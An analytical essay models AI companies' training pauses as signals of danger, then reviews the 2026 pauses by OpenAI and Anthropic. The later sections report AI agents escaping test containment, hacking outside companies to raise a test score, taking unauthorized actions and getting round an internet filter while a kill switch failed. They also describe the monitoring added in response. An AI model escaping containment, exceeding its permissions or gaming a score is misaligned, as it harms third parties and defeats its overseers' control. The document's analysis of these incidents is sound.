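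A government that responds as soon as a company announces a pause is relying on a forecast that the company will keep to it. Suppose a six-month pause would cost $600 million, but only $20 million of that in the first month. A company with reassuring evidence could announce the pause, get the response it wanted and resume after a month. The government can learn more by waiting, because each further month of the pause is new evidence to the extent that such a company would already have resumed. But if the danger is real, waiting delays the response to it.

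The company may also recover some of its losses by winning back customers when it resumes training. It would then recover its costs by ending the pause, whereas the government that built bomb shelters recovers its costs by carrying out its threat. Quek mentions such an inverse form of reducible cost, which makes it more expensive for the sender to do what it said and so makes the signal less credible. If most of the lost revenue comes back quickly, a short pause is cheap for any company, whatever evidence it has.

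A company could instead arrange to recover its costs only if it keeps the pause. For example, it could deposit money with a third party and forfeit it if it resumed before an outside auditor agreed that certain safety conditions had been met. Spending heavily on safety research that is useful only if the danger is real would also be closer to building a bomb shelter, because a company with reassuring evidence would expect less benefit from the research.

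A public promise to stay paused ties the company's hands only if someone will punish it for resuming early. Voters might punish a leader who surrenders territory, but a company's customers and investors may welcome a new model. If the company wrote the promise itself, it may also be free to change it, as AI companies have done with earlier commitments to pause. A contract with a penalty would bind the company more tightly if the penalty were larger than the profit from resuming and the other party wanted to collect it.

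## A model of a pause in AI development as a signal of danger

A company may pause AI development because it has found something alarming, because it wants the government to act, or because pausing costs it little. An official who sees only the pause has to work out which reason is likely, and a small model helps with that. The model's numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real company.

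### The company's choice

A company is H if its private evidence points to high danger and L if it points to low danger. The government initially believes there is a 10% chance that a given company is H.

A company that pauses loses profit *c*. A company that continues expects a loss *d*, which covers harm to itself and any harm to others that it cares about. But a share *r* of that loss happens even if the company pauses, because rivals build the same thing. This share measures how replaceable the company is. Pausing on its own therefore reduces the company's expected loss by (1 − *r*)*d*.

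A pause may also move the government. If the government believes that a pause means danger, it responds with probability *q*, for example by requiring every developer to pass safety tests. The response is worth *g* to the company, perhaps because the tests burden its rivals more. With probability *p* it also stops the rivals, which saves the company the remaining *rd*. Nothing happens if the company carries on. Pausing pays if

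(1 − *r*)*d* + *q*(*g* + *prd*) ≥ *c*

In the table, *d* is 20 for an H company and 2 for an L company, and *c* = 10, *g* = 3 and *p* = 0 unless stated otherwise. The government responds only if it thinks the company is at least 50% likely to be H. The middle columns show the left side of the formula, first if the government ignores the pause (*q* = 0) and then if it is certain to respond (*q* = 1).

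| Situation | H company: ignored, believed | L company: ignored, believed | Cost of pausing | Who pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to replace (*r* = 0.3) | 14, 17 | 1.4, 4.4 | 10 | only H |
| Easy to replace (*r* = 0.9) | 2, 5 | 0.2, 3.2 | 10 | nobody |
| Easy to replace, but the government may stop rivals (*r* = 0.9, *p* = 0.5) | 2, 14 | 0.2, 4.1 | 10 | only H |
| Easy to replace, with a large private reward (*r* = 0.9, *g* = 12) | 2, 14 | 0.2, 12.2 | 10 | H, and one L in nine |
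| Hard to replace, with a cheap pause (*r* = 0.3, *c* = 1) | 14, 17 | 1.4, 4.4 | 1 | both |
| Hard to replace, with a profitable danger (*r* = 0.3) | 14, 17 | 1.4, 4.4 | 25 for H, 1 for L | only L |

When rivals would cause only 30% of the loss, an H company saves 14 by pausing. That is more than the cost of 10, so it would pause even if nobody was watching. An L company would gain at most 4.4 by pausing, so it carries on. The government can conclude that a company is H if it pauses and L if it carries on.

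The government can learn from the H company's choice even though the company isn't trying to convince anyone, just as passers-by learn from people running out of a burning building. Neither type's choice depends on how the government reacts, so there is only one equilibrium, and the government doesn't have to guess what the company expects it to do.

### What replaceability does to the signal

If rivals would cause 90% of the loss, pausing saves the H company only 2, or 5 in total if the government responds. Neither the H company nor the L company pauses, so the government's belief stays at 10%.

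With these numbers, an H company that expects the government to ignore a pause will pause only if *r* is at most 0.5. If it expects a response, it will pause up to an *r* of 0.65. People sometimes argue that companies would stop building AI if it were really so dangerous. That inference is sound at *r* = 0.3, because an H company would have stopped. At *r* = 0.9 both types continue, so continued development is not evidence about the danger.

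Replaceability also weakens the signal in a less obvious way. If both types have the same cost *c* and the same reward *g*, an H company's benefit from pausing exceeds an L company's by

[1 − *r*(1 − *qp*)] × (*d* of H − *d* of L)

The reward cancels out of the difference between the two types because both receive it. With *p* = 0, the difference is 12.6 when *r* is 0.3, 1.8 when *r* is 0.9 and zero when *r* is 1. A company that thinks it is fully replaceable has the same reasons to pause whatever its evidence shows, so changing the cost of a pause could not make the pause informative.

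The leading developers say they are in roughly this position. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, argues that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" but would achieve much less than a joint one. The company expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so. In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition acknowledging that slowing down alone would put any lab at too great a disadvantage, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Labs and policymakers in the United States also fear that a lone slowdown would give China the lead.

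Anthropic goes further in its scaling policy, which sets out the safeguards it plans for more powerful models. It says that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the world could end up less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace. In the model, this means that *r* is above 1. At *r* = 1.1, a pause would increase an H company's expected loss by 2 and an L company's by only 0.2. A company that sincerely held this view would have less reason to pause if its evidence were more alarming, so an official who knew this could not be reassured by its decision to carry on.

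But a company's claim that it is replaceable is cheap talk, and a company that wanted to carry on for the money would make it too. Officials can estimate from outside how quickly rivals would catch up, but even a good estimate may mislead them, because a company acts on its own view of *r*. A company that wrongly believes it is fully replaceable will carry on even if it has alarming evidence.

*r* is not necessarily fixed either. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can each develop AI at any speed from zero to a maximum. Safety research advances at a constant speed below that maximum. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster may happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. Suppose profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race, and safety research advances at half of racing speed. If both firms instead keep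 level with safety research, their profits grow by 5% a year. Firms that start level with safety research would both rather stay level forever than race forever if the risk from racing is equivalent to a constant chance of disaster above 5% a year.

Whether the firms race or show restraint depends on the size of the risk. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting restraint is not. At intermediate levels, both can be equilibria of the kind Fudenberg and Koh mainly study, in which firms base their choices only on the current state of the race. When the risk is high, restraint is still an equilibrium but racing no longer is. A firm can then gain by slowing down alone, because its rival also wants to avoid the disaster.

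Rivals might then replace 90% of a minor danger but only 40% of a serious one. An H company would get 0.6 × 20 + 3 = 15 from a pause that the government believed, and an L company would get 3.2, so the pause would separate them again. However, both firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know how large the risk is, while in the pause model only the company knows what it has found, so its rivals slow down only if they believe the pause too. The companies also have to be able to see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain if new capabilities stay hidden for a while, because a firm can build a lead before its rival reacts.

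Their model also shows why *d* leaves out some dangers. Pausing further training does nothing about any danger from an AI model that already exists. If the alarming evidence concerns the company's current model rather than its next one, even an H company with no rivals may have little reason to stop training.

### If the government can stop the rivals

Suppose now that the government's response has a 50% chance of stopping the rivals. An easily replaced H company gets 2 from the pause itself, 3 from the response, and 0.5 × 0.9 × 20 = 9 from the chance that rivals stop. The total of 14 exceeds the 10 it gives up by pausing. An L company gets only 4.1, because it has little to fear from its rivals. The pause is informative again, and this time it is a deliberate signal, because the H company pauses to prompt a government response that might stop its rivals, which the company can't do by itself.

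The H company would lose 8 by pausing if the government ignored it, so it will pause only if it expects to be believed. If officials would dismiss any pause as a stunt, no company pauses and officials never discover their mistake. The intuitive criterion rules out this outcome because an L company would lose by pausing even if the government were sure to respond. But officials can apply the criterion only if they know roughly what an L company stands to gain.

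A lone pause by an easily replaced company therefore depends on *q* and *p*. If the government is certain to respond to a pause it believes, the response needs at least a 28% chance of stopping the rivals. If the government responds only half the time, that chance must be at least 72%.

*What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, in effect argues that both probabilities are high. It imagines Anthropic stopping capabilities work for three months, putting everything into safety and letting outsiders check that it had done so. The essay predicts that this would put enormous pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose leaders have said they would stop if others did, and give politicians another warning. It also argues that Anthropic's lead does little for safety, because any leading company will manage to make AI safe if that is easy, and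 nobody will if it is very hard.

That last argument gives a company less reason to pause than it seems to. If the same thing happens whoever builds the AI, *r* is close to 1, and the case for pausing depends entirely on how governments and rivals would react. One reader put the chance that a lone pause would become global at "very low" and thought Anthropic could use the gesture only once. Another thought it would work better later, when more researchers at other labs were worried. Both objections are about *p* and *q*, so a company could share them and still have the same evidence as one that paused.

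### When the company wants the government to act anyway

Critics of the AI companies usually say that *g* is large. Fudenberg and Koh mention the concern that intervention would mainly protect the leading companies' profits. The reward may also include publicity. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by emphasizing how frightening they are.

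If a company is again easily replaced and has no chance of stopping rivals, and *g* rises from 3 to 12, a believed pause is worth 14 to an H company and 12.2 to an L company, both more than the cost of 10. But if every company paused, the government would still put the chance of H at 10% and would not respond, so no company would want to pause.

The equilibrium with pauses lies in between. All H companies pause, and so does one in nine L companies. Out of 1,000 companies, 100 of each type pause, so a company that pauses is H with probability 50%. This leaves the government indifferent between responding and doing nothing. It responds to about 82% of pauses. At that rate, an L company that pauses gets 0.2 + 0.82 × 12, or about 10, which makes it indifferent between pausing and not pausing. An H company that pauses gets about 11.8 and strictly prefers to pause.

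The critics would be right about the motive in this case, and a pause would still raise the government's estimate from 10% to 50%. But on average the government would do no better than if it ignored pauses, because it would not act at 10% and would be indifferent between acting and doing nothing at 50%. Doubling the reward to 24 would lower the government's rate of response to 41% without leading more L companies to pause.

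The model also has an equilibrium without pauses. The intuitive criterion can't rule it out, because an L company would gain by pausing if the government were certain to respond. The stricter D1 test can, because an H company is willing to pause if the chance of a response is at least 67%, while an L company needs at least 82%. Under D1, officials should therefore attribute an unexpected pause to an H company. This is a weak basis for the inference, since the thresholds are only 15 percentage points apart and officials can't observe either one.

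A private reward can make a pause informative. At *g* = 3, nobody pauses. At *g* = 9, a believed pause is worth 11 to an H company and 9.2 to an L company, so only the H company pauses, and the government learns its type. The reward weakens the signal only once it is large enough to tempt L companies too, which happens here at 9.8. As with warnings, a critic therefore has to show that a company with reassuring evidence would have benefited enough to make pausing worthwhile.

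L companies might even gain more from the response than H companies, because safety tests are less of a burden for a company whose models can easily pass them. Suppose the response is worth 15 to an L company and 12 to an H company. The L company would then pause if the chance of a response was at least 65%, slightly below the 67% that an H company needs. Any chance high enough to make H companies pause would also make L companies pause, so no informative equilibrium exists. Patell and Guest found the same problem for a state trying to prove its restraint, because an aggressive state gains more from being trusted.

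### Cheap pauses and profitable dangers

If the cost falls to 1 for a company that is hard to replace, perhaps because the pause is short, an L company saves 1.4 by pausing, so it pauses even if the government ignores it. An H company also pauses, so the pause isn't evidence of unusual danger and the government's belief stays at 10%. The pause may still be sensible, since even the L company avoids more harm than it gives up in profit.

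The next table shows which costs produce which outcome, with *g* at 3 and *p* at 0. (For some costs there is also an outcome with no pauses, which the intuitive criterion or D1 rules out.)

| Who pauses | Belief after a pause | Cost if hard to replace (*r* = 0.3) | Cost if easy to replace (*r* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both types | 10% | below 1.4 | below 0.2 |
| H, and one L in nine | 50% | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.2 to 3.2 |
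| Only H | 100% | 4.4 to 17 | 3.2 to 5 |
| Nobody | no pause to judge | above 17 | above 5 |

If a company is hard to replace, its pause is fully informative across a wide range of costs, so an official who knows the cost only roughly can still draw the right conclusion. The range is narrow for a company that is easy to replace, and an official who thought the cost was 4 when it was 3 would conclude that danger was certain when its probability was only 50%.

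A costly pause can even be a sign of low danger, if pausing costs more when the danger is greater. A more capable model may be able to do more harm, but it also sells for more. Suppose pausing costs an H company 25, because it would be holding back the most valuable product in the industry, and costs an L company 1. The H company would gain only 14 from pausing, or 17 if the government responded, so it carries on. The L company pauses to save 1.4.

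A pause is then proof of *low* danger. A government that took it as a warning would respond to the harmless company and be reassured when the dangerous one did not pause. Spence's job-market model has the same weakness if able people have much better alternatives to studying. An H company would still pause at a cost of up to 14. It would not pause at a higher cost, because L companies pause anyway, so the government's belief would stay at 10% and it would not respond. The reversal therefore needs a strong link between danger and profit. Such a link is plausible for AI, where the ability to find flaws in software, for instance, is useful to both defenders and attackers.

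### Companies that differ in more than their evidence

In the model so far, a company's evidence determines everything else about it. Real companies with the same evidence can differ in how much they care about harm, how much money they have and how close they are to the lead.

Suppose companies differ in their values. A fifth are cautious and weigh harm ten times as heavily as ordinary companies, a fifth are indifferent and give it a tenth of the weight, and the rest are ordinary, like the companies above. The shares are the same among H and L companies. Let *r* be 0.3 and the cost 10. A cautious L company expects a loss of 20, just like an ordinary H company, and pauses for the same reason. An indifferent H company expects a loss of 2 and carries on.

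Among 1,000 companies, 80 of the 100 H companies and 180 of the 900 L companies now pause. A pause raises the probability that a company is H from 10% to only 31%, although every company that paused did so sincerely and gave up 10.

If the government knows a company's values, it can interpret a pause more accurately. An ordinary company pauses only if it is H, while a cautious one pauses either way, so a cautious company's pause leaves the government's estimate at 10%. A reputation for caution may make people trust a company's statements, but it makes the company's pauses less informative about danger. The same pause would be much stronger evidence of danger if it came from a company that had always dismissed the risks.

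Other income has a similar effect. If it let half of all companies pause at a cost of 1, all 100 H companies would pause along with 450 L companies, and a company that paused would have an 18% chance of being H. The companies that continued would all be L, so the government would learn more from a decision to continue than from a pause.

A company's technical position is harder to interpret. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* calls Anthropic's warning politically fraught because the company is a front-runner asking for a slowdown. A front-runner that pauses alone risks its lead, which raises *c* and usually makes the pause more convincing. But if it gets everyone to slow down, it may keep its lead, which raises *g*. Its support for a general slowdown is therefore weaker evidence of danger than pausing alone would be.

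*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) analyzes signals from senders who differ in two ways. A sender's *natural action* is what it would do if nobody drew conclusions from it. Its *gaming ability* determines how easily it can go beyond that to impress observers. The paper's applications include credit scores, school tests and web searches. For a pause, the natural action would be how many months the company would pause if nobody reacted. Its gaming ability would reflect how easily it could extend the pause to impress observers.

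An observer who sees a long pause can't tell whether the company was worried or was good at appearing worried. Single crossing fails because no single ranking of companies determines which ones find a longer pause more worthwhile. Frankel and Kartik's main result is that higher stakes make the action less informative about the natural action and more informative about gaming ability. In Spence's market, by contrast, a larger raise for graduates makes able workers need more schooling to stand out, but employers can still identify them.

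Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, use a simple version that shows how this happens. A sender with natural action η and gaming ability γ chooses

*x* = η + *m*βγ

where β is how strongly the observer reacts to *x*, and *m* measures the stakes, or how easily senders can manipulate *x*. Suppose η and γ are unrelated and vary equally. The share of the variation in *x* that comes from natural actions is then

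1 ÷ (1 + *m*²β²)

An observer who makes the best use of the data, taking senders' behavior as given, sets β equal to this share. Both are 0.68 when *m* is 1, 0.5 when *m* is 2, and 0.2 when *m* is 10. As *m* rises, the observer reacts less because the signal gets worse, but still reacts enough to make gaming worthwhile.

The observer can estimate more accurately by committing to react less than the data would justify. With *m* at 2, reducing β from 0.5 to about 0.42 discourages some gaming, raises the share from 50% to 59%, and lowers the observer's average squared error by 8%. But the government would have to keep to this commitment even though, once a company had paused, it would want to react more strongly.

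A larger audience can also make things worse. Frankel and Kartik show that letting more people see an action may leave the original observers less well informed, because it raises the stakes. If customers, investors and job applicants all think better of a company that pauses, the government learns less than it would from a pause that only it could see. (A second audience can also restrain a sender, as Farrell and Gibbons found for cheap talk.)

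Evidence from Brazil suggests that muddled signals are not always worse predictors. *Stakes and Signals* compares similar students who took the same standardized test, either to help assess their schools or to get into the country's top universities. When admission was at stake, the score gap between rich and poor students was wider, which fits the idea that richer families paid for test preparation. Yet the scores also predicted college performance better.

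The two findings are compatible, because Frankel and Kartik's result concerns natural ability, while the universities needed scores that predicted success at college. Whatever leads students to prepare well for a test may also help them later. Frankel and Kartik's model allows for this, since an observer who cares enough about the second trait should react more strongly to the signal. The usefulness of a muddled pause likewise depends on the observer. An agency choosing an AI supplier may want to know how cautious a company is, and could learn a lot about that from a pause, even if an official estimating the danger would learn very little from it.

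### What the company believes and what is true

Even if a pause proves that a company has alarming evidence, the evidence can be wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 companies have a dangerous model. Their tests raise the alarm at 40 of these and, by mistake, at 60 of the other 950. There are 100 H companies, as before, but only 40 of them have a dangerous model.

If only H companies pause, a pausing company is certain to be H, and the probability that its model is dangerous rises from 5% to 40%. A larger sacrifice can't raise that probability above 40%, because the government is already certain that the company is sincere. A government that had to be 50% sure the model was dangerous before acting would not act. If one L company in nine also paused, the probability of danger after a pause would be about 21%.

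The 40% depends on how good the company's tests are and how its staff interpret them. If people who already feared AI ran the tests and raised the alarm at 160 of the 950 harmless companies, the probability that a pause meant real danger would be only 20%, even though the pause would be just as sincere and expensive. Staff whose fortunes depend on the next model might make the opposite mistake and overlook a real danger, so that their company carried on without hiding anything.

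Pauses by several companies can be stronger evidence of danger than a pause by one. Suppose two companies test for a danger that is real for both or for neither, using tests as accurate as those above. If both pause because of separate evidence, the probability of danger rises from 5% to 89%. If they relied on the same test, or the second paused only because the first did, the probability is 40%, the same as after one pause.

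If one company pauses and the other carries on, the government has to consider what the second company would have done if it had seen alarming evidence. If it would have paused, its decision to carry on is reassuring, and the probability of danger is about 12%. If it would have carried on anyway because it thinks rivals would replace it, its decision is not evidence of safety or danger, and the probability stays at 40%. Officials therefore can't discount one company's pause solely because the other didn't pause.

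A commenter on *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* made the same distinction between belief and fact when discussing Claude Mythos, a powerful model that Anthropic had held back from general release. The commenter called the decision a strong signal of what Anthropic believed, but thought that without other evidence, politicians would mostly have dismissed it as arrogance or hype. The commenter considered banks and other financial institutions with very large security budgets more persuasive, and these were telling the US Treasury that the model was a big deal. They had their own reasons to assess the model correctly, and their judgment did not depend on how much revenue Anthropic had given up.

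## What AI companies gave up in the pauses of 2026 and how the pauses were read

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their training twice in 2026 but kept selling their existing models. The table lists the four halts in order, along with three statements by Anthropic or its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that stopped nothing but affected how people interpreted the halts.

| When | What happened | How long | Reason given |
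|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic withdraws its written commitment to pause | – | A lone pause could leave the world less safe |
| June | Anthropic calls for a coordinated pause | – | AI may soon build its own successors |
| Summer | OpenAI pauses some training | Two weeks | Its agents hacked other companies |
| Summer | Anthropic pauses some training and testing | Several weeks | Its agents took unauthorized actions |
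| September | Amodei calls for a slower pace | – | Faster progress and the OpenAI hack |
| September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Perhaps six weeks | An agent got around internet restrictions |
| November | Anthropic delays training its next model | At least six weeks | A higher safety standard, with no incident |

### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models got ahead of its safeguards. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set capability levels for its models and the safeguards that each level required. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as writing that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in that situation.

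Anthropic rewrote its policy on February 24, 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the second, stricter set of recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to follow them only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

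Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change in an announcement the same day. Its capability levels had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the end. Politicians had become less interested in safety rules. A company acting alone might also be unable to meet the strictest requirements, such as protecting its models from the best government hackers.

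The old policy resembled the binding rule that Sawada and colleagues studied, which a government adopts before it knows how determined it will be. Anthropic had said in advance what would make it stop, so outsiders could have inferred from a halt that a model had passed a known level without the right safeguards. After February, they had to guess the reason for any halt. But they lost less information than this suggests, because Anthropic itself decided whether a model had passed an ambiguous level, and it could rewrite the policy whenever it liked.

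The withdrawal is weak evidence about danger, because a company would want to drop the promise whether it expected an expensive pause or found the levels unworkable. The withdrawal mattered more for the credibility of later promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered any lab's safety commitments worthless. A critic in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the change from an unconditional to a conditional promise "massive".

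Those reactions were the penalty in a tied-hands signal, and Anthropic evidently preferred it to staying bound by its commitment. Investors did not seem to mind, and within about three months they valued the company at $965 billion.

### A call for a pause before a stock-market listing

That valuation was recent news on June 4, when Anthropic called for a coordinated pause. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had also filed confidentially for a stock-market listing the week before. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude now wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's systems, and warned that AI might soon design and train its successors. It would support a halt only if several well-funded labs in several countries stopped under the same conditions.

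Some observers suspected hype. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, had earlier accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning that it wanted safety rules to slow its rivals. Anthropic denies this. Nolan also pointed out that Anthropic had dropped its own pledge four months earlier, when Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone".

The call was close to cheap talk. Anthropic took some risk, because if the other labs had agreed, it would have had to stop or break its word in public. But Nolan thought agreement was unlikely because three of the main labs were preparing to sell shares. If the chance of agreement was 2%, Anthropic's expected loss from making the offer was 2% of what it would lose in a pause.

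Speaking to investors and the government at once can make a warning more credible, as with the manufacturer whose public warning lost it customers. But this works only if the warning hurts sales more when the product is safe. In this case, the alarming fact that a model writes 80% of its maker's code was also a reason to buy the model, so a company with reassuring evidence about control would have been happy to publish the same number.

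### Pauses after public incidents

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training.

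The pause lasted two weeks and covered *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. According to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI used the time to add monitoring tools that alert staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity and stop the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that window. It also brought in outside investigators, including Redwood Research, which concluded that the agents were chasing a score rather than following a long-term plan of their own.

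Outsiders learned very little from this pause that they had not already learned from the breach. After hacking another company, almost any lab would stop for two weeks, if only to limit its legal and political trouble. If 95% of companies with alarming private evidence would pause, and 90% of those with reassuring evidence would too, then the pause raises a 10% estimate of danger to only 10.5%. The breach was much better evidence, because its victims could confirm it and a lab with well-controlled agents would not have had one.

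Anthropic had stopped some work too, but didn't say so until September 1. In late July it disclosed incidents in which its own agents took unauthorized actions during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, it then halted outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly halted its own, and stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by September.

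It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security targets before going back. Those engineers would otherwise have been building products to sell, so reassigning them probably cost more in the short run than halting the training did.

A halt that a company doesn't announce cannot be an attempt to impress anyone at the time, so it is closer to what Frankel and Kartik call a natural action. That counts in Anthropic's favor. But Anthropic chose when to reveal the halt, and it might never have mentioned one that made it look bad. It also had incidents that any developer would have wanted to fix, so the halt is better evidence of competence than of hidden danger.

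Critics mostly complained about the form of these pauses. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. A popular commentator who posts as Roon asked for the next pause to come before an incident. Nolan thought the two rivals were now competing to look attentive to safety without slowing down so much that they lost customers.

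### The September calls and OpenAI's second pause

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on September 12, Amodei (2026) argued for a slower pace and gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and the Hugging Face breach had shown what a swarm of determined agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

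He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training". In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, on how the employees who signed that summer's petition used the word. Eth compared a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not bolting a giant rocket engine to the back of the car.

Amodei made one commitment that did not depend on anyone else, which was to give outside evaluators the kind of access Anthropic's employees have. He conceded that in the company's own safety reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) took this as an admission that a long report is not necessarily complete. She was right to notice it, because a company that selects its own evidence can leave out bad results, and readers cannot distinguish them from things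 it had no reason to report.

The rest of the plan needed industry or governments to act. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is a sensible aim, but it makes his call for coordination weaker evidence of danger, as it would for any front-runner that supported a general slowdown.

The White House did respond. Amodei later wrote that its Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps across the industry, and that the administration had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. We can't tell how much of this was due to his essay and how much to the summer's breaches.

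On September 20, an internal OpenAI research model found a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch also failed. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the agent reached a public chatbot service, and that OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models.

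This pause was wider than OpenAI's first, and probably longer. One LessWrong commenter later estimated that safety problems had slowed the company by about six weeks that autumn. The pause was again a response to a known failure, so the same objection applies. But this escape involved visiting a chatbot, so there was no hacked company with a reason to complain, and OpenAI may have had more choice about whether to tell anyone. A lab whose containment worked would have had no such escape to report, so OpenAI's admission of the escape and a broken kill switch is stronger evidence of a control problem than the pause that followed.

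### A delay that no incident prompted

Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, after an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. Eleven days later, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data.

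*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Amodei writes that the company wanted better security for the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it, and better alignment, meaning behavior that matches what its makers intend. He says that no incident, or credible concern about one, led to the delay, and that it could last longer if progress by January was not good enough.

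The company made other sacrifices at the same time. It was moving more than 100 technical staff, including senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the company had also held back some releases until it improved its filters against misuse, and had limited its staff's use of a new model during further testing. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build the next one.

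### What the delay cost

The delay left Anthropic's existing models on sale, as Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, so current revenue is a poor measure of what it cost. As a rough estimate, if the delay pushed back all of Anthropic's future profits by six weeks and investors discount those profits at 10% a year, a company worth $965 billion would lose about 1.1% of its value, or $10.5 billion. The actual cost should be well below that, because products already on sale keep earning, and chips that aren't training a new model can serve customers or run experiments.

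The next model may be set back by less than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the delay would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days because research continued in the meantime, though he thought this estimate was slightly low. If the commercial delay were equally short, the same calculation would give a cost of $0.5 billion to $0.8 billion. He expected the 14-day wait to have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept that wait in place while AI took over more of the research, he estimated that it would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks.

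These sums leave out customers who switch to a rival and never return. Each 1% of future profits lost that way would cost another $9.7 billion. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead, but it is unclear whether the company gave up that much, because people disagree about how far the delay sets back the next model.

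| Assumption | Cost at a $965 billion valuation |
|---|---|
| All future profits arrive two or three days late | $0.5–0.8 billion |
| All future profits arrive six weeks late | $10.5 billion |
| Six weeks late, and rivals take 2% of future profits | about $30 billion |

Investors did not behave as if they had lost any of these sums. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened, which is about $68 billion on the $965 billion valuation. Part of the rise may have been a recovery, because Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, relays a Reuters report that the price had fallen below the $83 offer price the week before. Investors were also reacting to everything else in the essay, including Amodei's proposals for new laws.

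Still, if a company expects the market to reward a delay, the cost *c* in the pause model is negative, and a company with reassuring evidence will delay too. The strength of the signal therefore depends on what Anthropic expected when it made the decision, before the market responded. Its managers might well have feared a fall. But after this episode, the next company to announce a short delay will have less reason to fear a fall, so its delay will be a weaker signal.

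### What the delay could reveal about danger

This delay is more informative than OpenAI's pauses in one respect. No public embarrassment forced it, so a company with reassuring evidence had less reason to copy it. But both of its stated purposes are useful to any developer. A thief who copied the weights would get the company's most valuable asset whether or not the model was dangerous, and a model that does what its makers intend is a better product.

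An official also could not have concluded from Amodei's denial of an incident that Anthropic had found nothing worrying, because a company can learn that a model has alarming abilities without anything going wrong. Nolan reports that rumors were already circulating that Anthropic had found ways to defeat encryption, and Anthropic's joint announcement with OpenAI about weaknesses in cryptography came less than a week later. Nothing shows that this discovery caused the delay.

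Few people could check the delay. Anthropic had given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture employee-like access, so they could presumably find out whether a training run had started. They would find it harder to establish that the company had really meant to start one in November. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would spend the gap on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that after such a public statement, an employee would expose a sham. That is a reasonable argument against a secret training run, but employees would have nothing to expose if the gap would have happened anyway.

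Suppose, as a guess, that a company with alarming evidence would be twice as likely to take a delay like this as one without. An official who initially saw a 10% chance that the company had such evidence should then raise it to about 18%. Part of that increase is due to the transfer of more than 100 staff, which takes people away from building the next product and is harder to pass off as a normal gap in the schedule.

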